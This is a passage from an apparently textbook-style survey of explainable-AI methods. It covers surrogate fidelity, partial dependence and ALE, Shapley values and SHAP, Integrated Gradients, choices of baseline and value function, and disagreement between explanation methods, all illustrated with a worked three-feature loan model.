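Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines the disagreement between a surrogate and a model as an average over a stated distribution μ of inputs:

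D_μ(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from μ

A lower value means higher fidelity. Another common measure is R², which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses. It equals 1 for a perfect imitation and is negative for a surrogate that does worse than a constant. With the weights used above, the LIME surrogate for the loan applicant has an R² of 0.82. Limited to one feature, the surrogate keeps income, and its R² falls to 0.73.

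Burger tested whether a surrogate can fit a model well on average but badly close to the input being explained. The model was a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. For each of 50 inputs near the border between the classes, Burger fitted a simple surrogate to 3,000 random points around the input and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the input. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so they hardly affected the average. The gap may be smaller for inputs far from the border, where the model is easier to approximate.

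High fidelity does not determine which features matter either, because several different linear functions can imitate a curved one about equally well. In another of Burger's experiments, the model was a random forest trained on US census data, and the explanations covered 250 people. Shuffling the features among the sampled neighbours changed the top-ranked feature for 20% of the people, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. The disagreement with the forest rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

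LIME's sampling gave a different top feature for 90% of the people and a disagreement of 0.017. A detector flagged 36% of LIME's altered inputs as unusual, compared with 10% of real records it had not seen. LIME's sampling differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the results. Many successors to LIME try to improve the sampling, and *ABLE* (2025) lists several of them.

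### Curves over a feature's whole range

To see what happens further from the input, one can run a feature through all its values while everything else about a person stays the same. The result is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced. For feature j and person i it is:

ICE_i(x_j) = f(x_j, the other features of person i)

Partial dependence, an older method, is the average of these curves over all n people in the data:

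PD_j(x_j) = (1/n) Σ_i f(x_j, the other features of person i)

Suppose that each of the three loan features is an independent toss of a fair coin. There are then four equally common kinds of people for whom savings can vary:

| Other features | Output without savings | Output with savings |
|---|---|---|
| No income, no guarantor | 0 | 0 |
| No income, guarantor | 0 | 0 |
| Income, no guarantor | 0 | 1 |
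| Income, guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The partial dependence for savings rises from 1/4 to 1/2. For income it rises from 0 to 3/4, because having an income gets everyone approved except those with neither savings nor a guarantor.

The table also shows why savings score zero locally but not on average. The applicant belongs to the fourth row, where the curve is flat. The average rises only because of the people in the third row, who have an income but no guarantor. Partial dependence therefore depends on the population as well as the model. If nine applicants in ten had a guarantor, there would be fewer people in the third row, and the rise would shrink from 0.25 to 0.05 with the same model.

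An average can hide an effect completely. Take f = x₁x₂, where both features are independent and vary symmetrically around zero. Each individual curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂. Half of the lines rise and half fall, so the partial dependence is flat, and a reader might conclude that x₁ does nothing. Plotting the individual curves shows the effect. Shifting them to start at the same height, as in a centred plot, makes differences in shape easier to see.

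### When features are correlated

Partial dependence has the same weakness as permutation importance, because it combines every value of a feature with every person's other features, whether or not such people exist. This problem arises with age and tenure in *TWICE* (2026), a study of a model that predicts wages, where the curve for tenure would include predictions for very young workers who have spent decades at their firm.

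*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how much this can distort the curve. The paper fits a regression tree with 100 leaves to 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². At x₁ = 0.2, partial dependence averages the tree's outputs over all values of x₂, including those near 1, although every real point with x₁ near 0.2 also has x₂ near 0.2. The tree's outputs were much too high in the region with x₁ near 0.2 and x₂ near 1, where there were no data, so the curve was too high as well.

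The same problem occurred with neural networks. Apley trained 50 of them on noisy versions of the data, and many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Yet networks with these settings predicted new data almost as well as the noise allowed. Measuring predictive accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the test data had no points in the empty corners either.

One might instead average only over people who really have the value in question:

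M_j(x_j) = E[f(X) | X_j = x_j]

This avoids the empty corners but mixes the effects of different features. In Apley's example, points with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so the curve for x₁ includes most of the effect of x₂. Likewise, if nearly all savers had an income, the bank would approve savers more often even if its model ignored savings.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposes, solve both problems by averaging changes in the output rather than the output itself:

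ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z] dz − constant, with z running from the lowest value up to x

In practice, we split the feature's range into K intervals. For each person in an interval, we run f with the feature at the upper edge and at the lower edge, and subtract the second output from the first. We then average these differences within each interval and add up the averages from left to right. The altered inputs stay realistic because each person's value moves only within its own interval. Terms that depend only on other features cancel in the subtraction, as x₂² does in x₁ + x₂². In Apley's simulations, the ALE curves were close to the true effects for the tree and for all 50 networks.

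ALE is also faster, since it needs two runs per person instead of one for each point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence takes 25 times as many runs. But ALE has costs of its own:

- **It needs more data.** Wide intervals blur the curve, and narrow ones contain few people. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that the sampling variance of partial dependence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but that of ALE only in proportion to about K/n. In one simulation with an overfitted model, they estimated curves from 250 held-out points instead of 1,250 training points. The total variance hardly changed for partial dependence (0.23 to 0.24) but rose from 0.10 to 0.60 for ALE. They found the bias from reusing training data negligible, and often recommend doing so for the larger sample.
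- **It is harder to interpret.** Each part of the curve comes from different people, so the whole curve need not describe anybody. For f = x₁x₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the ALE curve for x₁ is ρx₁²/2 plus a constant. This is a U-shape, though the output is a straight line in x₁ for every individual. Apley considers it unclear whether this curve or the flat partial dependence is more meaningful, and advises against reading either without a plot of the interaction.
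- **It does not help with yes-or-no features.** Such a feature has a single interval, from 0 to 1, which contains everybody. ALE then gives the same rise as partial dependence and relies on the same unrealistic combinations.

### Surrogates for the whole model

A global surrogate is one readable model that imitates f everywhere, or at least wherever people will use it:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(g(X), f(X))], with X drawn from the distribution D of inputs

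Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that fitting a surrogate model to another model's predictions is also called model distillation or student-teacher learning. *ReasonX* (2026) shows how to do this in a few lines of code. It trains a neural network, collects the labels the network predicts, and fits a decision tree with at most three levels to those labels instead of the real ones. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses one definition for local and global surrogates, which requires low complexity and low error on some region. The two kinds differ only in the region.

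For the loan model, "approve if there is an income" is a global surrogate that agrees with f on seven of the eight inputs. It is the same function, g = a, that was the local approximation at the applicant. It differs from f only in approving people who have an income and nothing else. Its fidelity is 87.5% with fair-coin features, but would be 75% if such people made up a quarter of the bank's applicants.

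*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity as minimising the error plus λ times the complexity. If complexity is the number of features used, the income rule has an error of 1/8 and a complexity of 1, and the full model has an error of 0 and a complexity of 3. The income rule is best for any λ between 1/16 and 1/4. For smaller λ the full model is best, and for larger λ the best surrogate refuses everybody.

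The choice of the family G also matters a lot. No linear function reproduces the loan model's outputs, but a points system does. It gives two points for an income and one each for savings and a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least three points.

Some complex models also have an exact surrogate. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that one can convert any random forest into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. But even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that deciding whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

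Approximate surrogates are becoming easier to make. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 medical models using only queries to them, in a median of 16 minutes. Its surrogates were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32. They were least faithful for neural networks, with an average R² of 0.92.

### How simple can an accurate surrogate be?

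Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for limits that hold for every method. Rao measures the complexity K(g) of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. The smallest error possible for an explanation of complexity at most k is then:

ε_f(k) = inf { error(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

Rao proves that any explanation simpler than f must differ from f on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a shorter program that agreed with f everywhere would be the shortest program for f. The theorem makes Rudin's objection to surrogates precise, but it does not establish how large the error is or whether it affects any input that matters. For example, if nobody with an income lacked both savings and a guarantor, the income rule would never be wrong in practice.

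A second result is that the complexity needed to explain a function with limited steepness grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, but exponentially with the number of features. For example, dividing each feature's range into ten steps gives 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten, and in the worst case every cell needs its own value. Real models can be far simpler than the worst case, since a linear model with ten features needs only eleven numbers.

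Rao concludes from such results that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao defines an explanation as something that has to stand in for f, so this conclusion, like Rudin's objection, applies only to explanations of that kind.

Rao also proves that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate in their region. This suggests covering a complex model with several simple surrogates. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start with a large set of local surrogates, for example one for each data point, and look for a small subset S that can replace them all. One of their criteria is coverage, the share of data points for which at least one surrogate in S has an error of no more than ε:

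C(S, ε) = (1/n) × the number of points j with min over i in S of ℓ(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) ≤ ε

Finding the best subset is computationally hard, so a greedy algorithm adds one surrogate at a time, always the one that covers the most new points. The resulting subset is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many points as the best subset of the same size, and in the paper's experiments it came close to the best. For many problems, five surrogates were enough to imitate the model faithfully.

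Two surrogates are enough for the loan model. The function g = a covers seven of the eight inputs. The eighth is the person who has only an income, and the local approximation there is g = b + c, since either savings or a guarantor would get that person the loan. But anyone who uses the two surrogates also has to know which one applies to whom. The coverage formula assigns each point the surrogate that fits it best, and finding that surrogate requires the output of f. Without f, the user needs a further rule ("use the second function for people who have only an income"), which contains the exception that the income rule left out.

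## How much did each input contribute to an output?

An attribution usually divides a difference, namely the output for the input x minus the output for a baseline x′, the reference input. The loan applicant has an income, savings and a guarantor, and her output is 1. Someone with none of the three gets 0. An attribution splits that difference into one number φ per feature:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

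Each input's contribution would be easy to measure if the model only added up its features. In the loan model, however, an income has no effect without savings or a guarantor, and neither of those has any effect without an income. Dividing the output among the inputs therefore requires a rule for sharing out their joint effects.

### Averaging over orderings

The best-known rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it. His answer was to let them join one at a time, credit each with the change on joining, and average over all the orders in which they could join. For the loan applicant, compared with someone who has nothing, there are six orders:

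| Order of joining | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, savings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Savings, income, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings, guarantor, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantor, income, savings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantor, savings, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The general formula needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S count as known. Here the unknown features take the baseline's values. With N for the set of all d features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

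φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S. For example, savings add something only when S contains just the income, which happens in one order out of six.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).
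- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

The loan model shows how the proof works. Its formula multiplies out to ab + ac − abc. The term ab equals 1 only if income and savings are both present, so the dummy axiom gives the guarantor 0 for this term, and symmetry and efficiency give income and savings 1/2 each. The term ac likewise gives income and the guarantor 1/2 each, and abc gives each feature 1/3. By additivity, income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and savings get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Every value function is a weighted sum of such terms (plus a constant), so the axioms always determine each feature's share uniquely.

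### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this rule to a model's features. It normally compares the input with a whole population instead of one baseline. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the explained person's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The amount to divide is then f(x) minus the model's average output over the population.

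If the three loan features are independent tosses of a fair coin, three of the eight equally common kinds of applicant get a loan. The average output is 3/8, which leaves 5/8 to divide. The Shapley values are 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for savings and guarantor. They are the average of eight separate comparisons, one with each kind of applicant:

- Three kinds already get a loan, and every feature scores 0 against them.
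- Three kinds lack an income but have savings, a guarantor or both. Against them, income scores 1 and the others 0.
- One kind has only an income. Against that person, savings and guarantor score 1/2 each.
- One kind has nothing, which gives the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 from before.

Income scores 11/24 here instead of 2/3 because the applicant is now compared with a different group, half of whom have an income. The model and the applicant have not changed.

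Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on all 2^d sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The values can instead be estimated by averaging over a random sample of orders. For decision trees and forests, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

KernelSHAP, which works for any model, fits a linear function to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy that keeps k of the d features gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, so the linear function must match the model exactly on the baseline and the explained input. For the loan applicant and the all-zero baseline, the other six copies have equal weights, and the best fit is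 again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. LIME's scores for the same copies were 0.89, 0.22 and 0.22, which add up to 1.33 instead of 1 because LIME doesn't require an exact match on those two inputs.

### Integrated Gradients

Features such as pixel brightness can also change gradually, which allows a different rule. The gradient at the input alone can understate a feature's contribution. For example, Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has levelled off by x = 1, where its derivative is only 0.034. A method that uses only that derivative would make the feature seem almost irrelevant.

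Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum over all features of (x_i − x′_i) times ∂f/∂x_i. The integral of each term from 0 to 1 is that feature's score, and the integral of the whole slope is h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

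On the line from (0, 0, 0) to the loan applicant, all three features equal α. The derivative for income, b + c − bc, becomes 2α − α², whose integral is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The derivative for savings, a(1 − c), becomes α − α², whose integral is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Both integrals equal the corresponding Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the formula is a sum of products in which no feature appears twice in the same product. For a product of k features, the derivative with respect to each feature is α^(k−1) at a fraction α of the way along the line. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so integrated gradients divides the product equally among the features. Shapley's rule does the same, and both methods add up each feature's shares from the separate products.

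The two methods disagree if we replace a with a², which doesn't change any of the eight outputs. The Shapley values stay the same, but Integrated Gradients now gives 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12, because it also uses outputs for fractional inputs, such as half an income and half a guarantor. Those outputs are meaningless here, so Shapley values are the better choice for yes-or-no features. A pixel can take intermediate values, and the behaviour of f at those values may matter.

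Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a neural network instead. It starts with the output as the total "relevance" and passes it down layer by layer, so that each layer's total stays the same. In the simplest version, a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj ] R_j

Here w_ij is the weight of the connection from i to j. Other versions change the rule to avoid dividing by numbers near zero or to favour positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey point out that some rules can give relevance to an input that the output does not depend on. One common version is the same as multiplying each input by its gradient if the network has rectified linear units (which pass on positive sums and output 0 otherwise) and no constant terms.

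### Choosing the baseline and the path

Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that attributions can depend on: the baseline, the path, the value function, the distribution of altered inputs (called the neighbourhood in LIME) and the rule for passing relevance through a network. Every method requires at least one of these choices, but none requires all five. The loan applicant's scores show how much the baseline and the path matter.

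| Comparison | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing, all orders or the straight path | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Someone with only an income | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Someone with savings and a guarantor but no income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over fair-coin applicants | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |
| Someone with nothing, adding income, then savings, then guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

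Every row is correct, even though income's score ranges from 0 to 1 across them. An applicant who asks why the bank treated her differently from a colleague with the same salary should get the second row, where her income contributed nothing because the colleague earns the same amount.

For images, a common baseline is all black. The factor x_i − x′_i then gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model recognises a black cat by its fur. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline avoids this, but the scores then measure what the sharp detail contributed. Another option is to average the scores over many real images used as baselines, much as SHAP averages over its population.

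The last row comes from a path that changes one feature at a time. Completeness holds for this path, as it does for any smooth enough path, because the total depends only on the two endpoints, but how the total is divided between the features depends on the path. With a single baseline, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its attributions over all such stepwise paths, while Integrated Gradients uses one straight path.

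### Marginal and conditional value functions

The choice of value function has caused the most argument. The dispute is over whether the features outside S should vary as they do in the whole population or as they do among people who share the known values of the features in S.

Suppose a bank's model uses the income entry on an application but not the job entry, so that g(income, job) = income. Half of the applicants have both a job and an income, and the other half have neither. We want to explain the model's output for an applicant who has both.

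| What counts as known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Job | 1/2 | 1 |
| Income and job | 1 | 1 |

The *marginal* value function (many papers call it interventional) draws the unknown entries from the whole population, so knowing that the person has a job leaves the expected output at 1/2. The *conditional* value function (also called observational) draws them from people with the same known values. Since everyone with a job has an income, knowing that the person has a job raises the expected output to 1. The marginal Shapley values are 1/2 for income and 0 for the job. The conditional Shapley values are 1/4 each, even though the model never uses the job entry.

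Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, build their case for marginal values around an example with this structure. They distinguish a person's real properties from the entries that someone types into the program. Only the entries cause the output, whatever the causal relations between jobs and incomes. To find the effect of an entry, we should therefore set it and leave the other entries distributed as they are in the population, which is the marginal calculation. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. It counts a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the response unchanged, however strongly the feature and the response are associated. By that test, the job entry is causally irrelevant to the output.

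Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal values as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal values should have been the definition, which would mean that researchers who developed better estimates of the conditional values were making SHAP worse.

Like permutation importance, marginal values can rely on unrealistic inputs, such as someone with a job and no income. An attacker can exploit this weakness. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

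The loan model gives a less extreme case. Suppose that no applicant has both savings and a guarantor without also having an income, and that the other seven kinds of applicant are equally common. The marginal scores are about 0.38 for income and 0.10 each for savings and guarantor, while the conditional scores are about 0.22 for income and 0.18 each for the other two. Income gets less credit under the conditional rule because anyone with both savings and a guarantor must have an income, so learning about income adds nothing once those two are known.

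### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each side is right, but for different applications. They study linear models, where the difference is easy to see. With weights β and feature means μ, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i). Conditional Shapley values spread credit among correlated features. For f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that have mean zero, the marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have correlation ρ, their conditional values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so both equal 2.5 when ρ = 1.

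For the model's side, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model of the log odds, a feature's marginal value is the amount the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values measure, but it is not independent evidence that applicants need them.

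Conditional values can be the better choice when the goal is to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes the model had ignored. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would prefer that list. But Chen and colleagues also found that marginal values work with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, so the biologist could change the model instead of the explanation method.

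In a third case, they predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received conditional credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. They suggest this could help detect a model that depends on a protected characteristic through its correlates, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can do so as well.

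*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the slogan and argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It splits each conditional value into the feature's direct effect and an indirect effect through other features that depend on it. In the job example, the job's value of 1/4 would be entirely indirect. The paper recommends marginal values for a court and conditional values for a hospital. Reporting the direct and indirect effects separately seems better than reporting their sum, because readers can then see whether the model uses the feature.

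Suppose that, in the job example, a second bank's model uses only the job entry and ignores income. It gives the same output as the first model for every real applicant, so the conditional values are 1/4 and 1/4 for both. The marginal values differ because they show which entry each model uses. Someone who cares only about real applicants may reasonably treat the two models as equivalent, but only the first bank would refuse an applicant who later lost her income and kept an unpaid job. Marginal values are therefore better for questions about how the output depends on each input, provided that someone checks how much they rely on unrealistic inputs.

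*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise that replaces observing a feature with setting it in the world and letting the effects follow. If jobs produce incomes, giving someone a job raises the first bank's output, so the job scores 1/4. For the second bank, income scores 0, because giving someone an income does not produce a job. If a common cause explains the correlation instead, the results equal the marginal values. The method requires knowledge of the causal structure.

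Conditional values are also hard to estimate in practice because they need the distribution of the unknown features for every set of known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this as their disadvantage. One could estimate the distributions from matching records, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds the results highly sensitive to sparse data. For instance, if only one record matches an exact income figure, the income alone seems to determine the output. Newer work, such as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), estimates the distributions with large pretrained models for tables. That paper describes conditional values as standard, whereas Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values as the default for tables. The term "SHAP values" in a paper may therefore refer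 to either kind.

### How much do methods disagree in practice?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often attributions conflict and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared. The interviewees said two methods disagreed when they gave different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs.

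Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The data were criminal records from COMPAS, German credit applications, news articles and photographs.

- **Criminal records.** There are 15 ways to pair six methods. For a neural network with seven features, 14 of the pairs ranked the features in partly opposite order (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants.
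- **News articles.** For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.
- **Photographs.** LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

Random sampling probably explains little of this. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stabilized, and for the criminal records they computed KernelSHAP from all 128 sets of features.

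They then showed 25 practitioners, about half of them from the interviews, pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a conflict, they relied on KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and on Gradient × Input in 7.0%. They commonly based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, its match with their intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Hardly any of them seem to have asked what question each method answers. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them.

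Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. Krishna and colleagues found that, on tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed with both in the second. These results fit the argument well, because the first pair measures how the output responds to a change in the input, whereas the second measures each input's contribution compared with a baseline.

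Two explanations can give the same input opposite signs and both be right. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called that a clear disagreement. If the applicant has never been bankrupt, a bankruptcy would raise her risk of denial, so the response is positive. Her clean record lowered her risk compared with an average applicant, who may have been bankrupt, so the contribution is negative.

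The reply does not cover methods that share all their choices and still give different results. In that case, at least one result has been computed inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error.

Other researchers try to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can choose how much of it they want. This produces a different model on which the methods agree, but it doesn't show which method was right about the original. Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *How can we trust opaque systems?* warns that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so it first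 requires each method to give consistent explanations in related cases. The paper adds that the correct explanation is usually unknown. For attributions, that is true only until the baseline and value function are fixed, because those choices determine the Shapley values, even if calculating them takes a lot of computation.

### Do axioms settle which attribution is right?

Shapley's theorem starts from a game's value function, so someone has to turn the model into a game before applying it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that a game takes a set of players as its input, whereas a model takes numbers. Shapley's four axioms do not cover how to convert one into the other. Once that is done, only one rule satisfies all four axioms, so from that point on the theorem looks like the argument by derivation that Bordt and colleagues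 accept.

In the job example, conditional Shapley values give credit to an entry the model ignores, even though Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom. Janzing and colleagues note that these facts are consistent, because the axiom applies to v and not to f. In the conditional game, the job is not a dummy, because knowing it changes the expected output. One can also require a dummy axiom for f, which rules out conditional values. Chen and colleagues reply that this axiom is unhelpful to the biologist, who wants genes to receive credit even if the model ignores them.

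Axioms for the model itself don't determine a unique method either. Janzing and colleagues cite a theorem that all attributions that are complete, give zero to unused features, depend only on f and are linear in f are averages over paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that also treats symmetric features equally, but averages over several paths can do so too, including the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. The version of the loan formula with a² therefore has two answers for income, 5/6 and 2/3, that both satisfy all these axioms.

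Each axiom is also open to question when the subject is a model instead of a group of players:

- **Symmetry.** Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 1 or 2 and independent of the other. The first is 2 for 90% of people and the second for 50%. For someone with two 2s, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, although f treats the features alike. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* considers this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the rarer value does more to set this person apart from the average, and they seem right if that is the question. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) finds the four axioms often too restrictive and gives up symmetry, so that causal knowledge can decide which orders count. If only orders that begin with the income counted, the loan applicant's scores would be 0, 1/2 and 1/2.
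- **Efficiency.** The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives every set of other features equal weight instead of every order. For the loan applicant and the all-zero baseline it gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to more than 1. It is no way to divide a total, but it does answer a clear question: how much does this feature add, on average, if each of the others is present or absent by the toss of a coin?

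Choosing between methods means choosing a comparison as well as a set of axioms. Sarpong and Commey suggest that the choice comes down to the axioms, but the different baselines in the loan table all satisfy the same axioms and still give income anything from 0 to 1. Once the comparison is fixed, axioms turn a vague request for fair shares into one checkable answer. They can also conflict with other aims, since impossibility theorems show that complete and linear attributions may fail to reveal how the model behaves on other inputs.

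### A checklist for reporting attributions

The numbers mean little unless readers know which choices produced them, so Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study should report. A complete report for the loan applicant's Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would fit in a small table.

| Item to report | Entry for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | f = a(b + c − bc); the decision, 0 or 1, for the input (1, 1, 1) |
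| Features, grouping and display | Three yes-or-no features; signed scores, not rescaled |
| Baseline | Someone with none of the three |
| Value function or distribution of altered inputs | Unknown features take the baseline's values |
| Path or set of orders | All six orders |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
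| Sanity check | The scores change with the model: for f = b they would be 0, 1 and 0 |
| Measure of faithfulness or stability | Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 1, 0 and 0, not by 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |
| Known ways to fail in this setting | Uses inputs such as (0, 1, 1), which may not occur among real applicants |

The scores were never meant to predict the effect of removing one feature, so the entry on faithfulness is not the failure it appears to be. Readers can tell this from the entries for the baseline and the orders, but only if they know some of the theory. The checklist would be more useful with an eleventh item that states the question in plain words. For this example, the item would be, "If this applicant had started with nothing and acquired her income, savings and guarantor in a random order, how likely is each to have been the one that got her the loan?"

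## Which inputs are enough to fix the output, and which would have to change?

The loan applicant cannot work out from her Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 which features she could lose and still get the loan. She needs to know which of her features are enough for an approval by themselves, and which would have to change for a refusal. Each answer is a set of features rather than a list of scores. Finding it requires deciding which inputs count as possible, but not choosing a baseline or value function.

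### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) define both kinds of answer in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For a set S of features, let (x_S; z) be the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. Then S is a *sufficient reason* for the output f(x) if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every input z

and a *contrastive reason* if

f(z_S; x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input z.

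A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can alter the output when only their values change. A reason of either kind remains one when features are added, so the interesting reasons are minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped. Much of the literature calls minimal sufficient reasons "abductive explanations". A minimal reason may still have more features than another reason of the same kind.

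The applicant has an income, savings and a guarantor, and her minimal sufficient reasons are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. With either pair, the bank approves her whether or not she has the third feature. Income alone is not enough, because the bank refuses someone who has only an income. Savings and a guarantor are not enough without an income.

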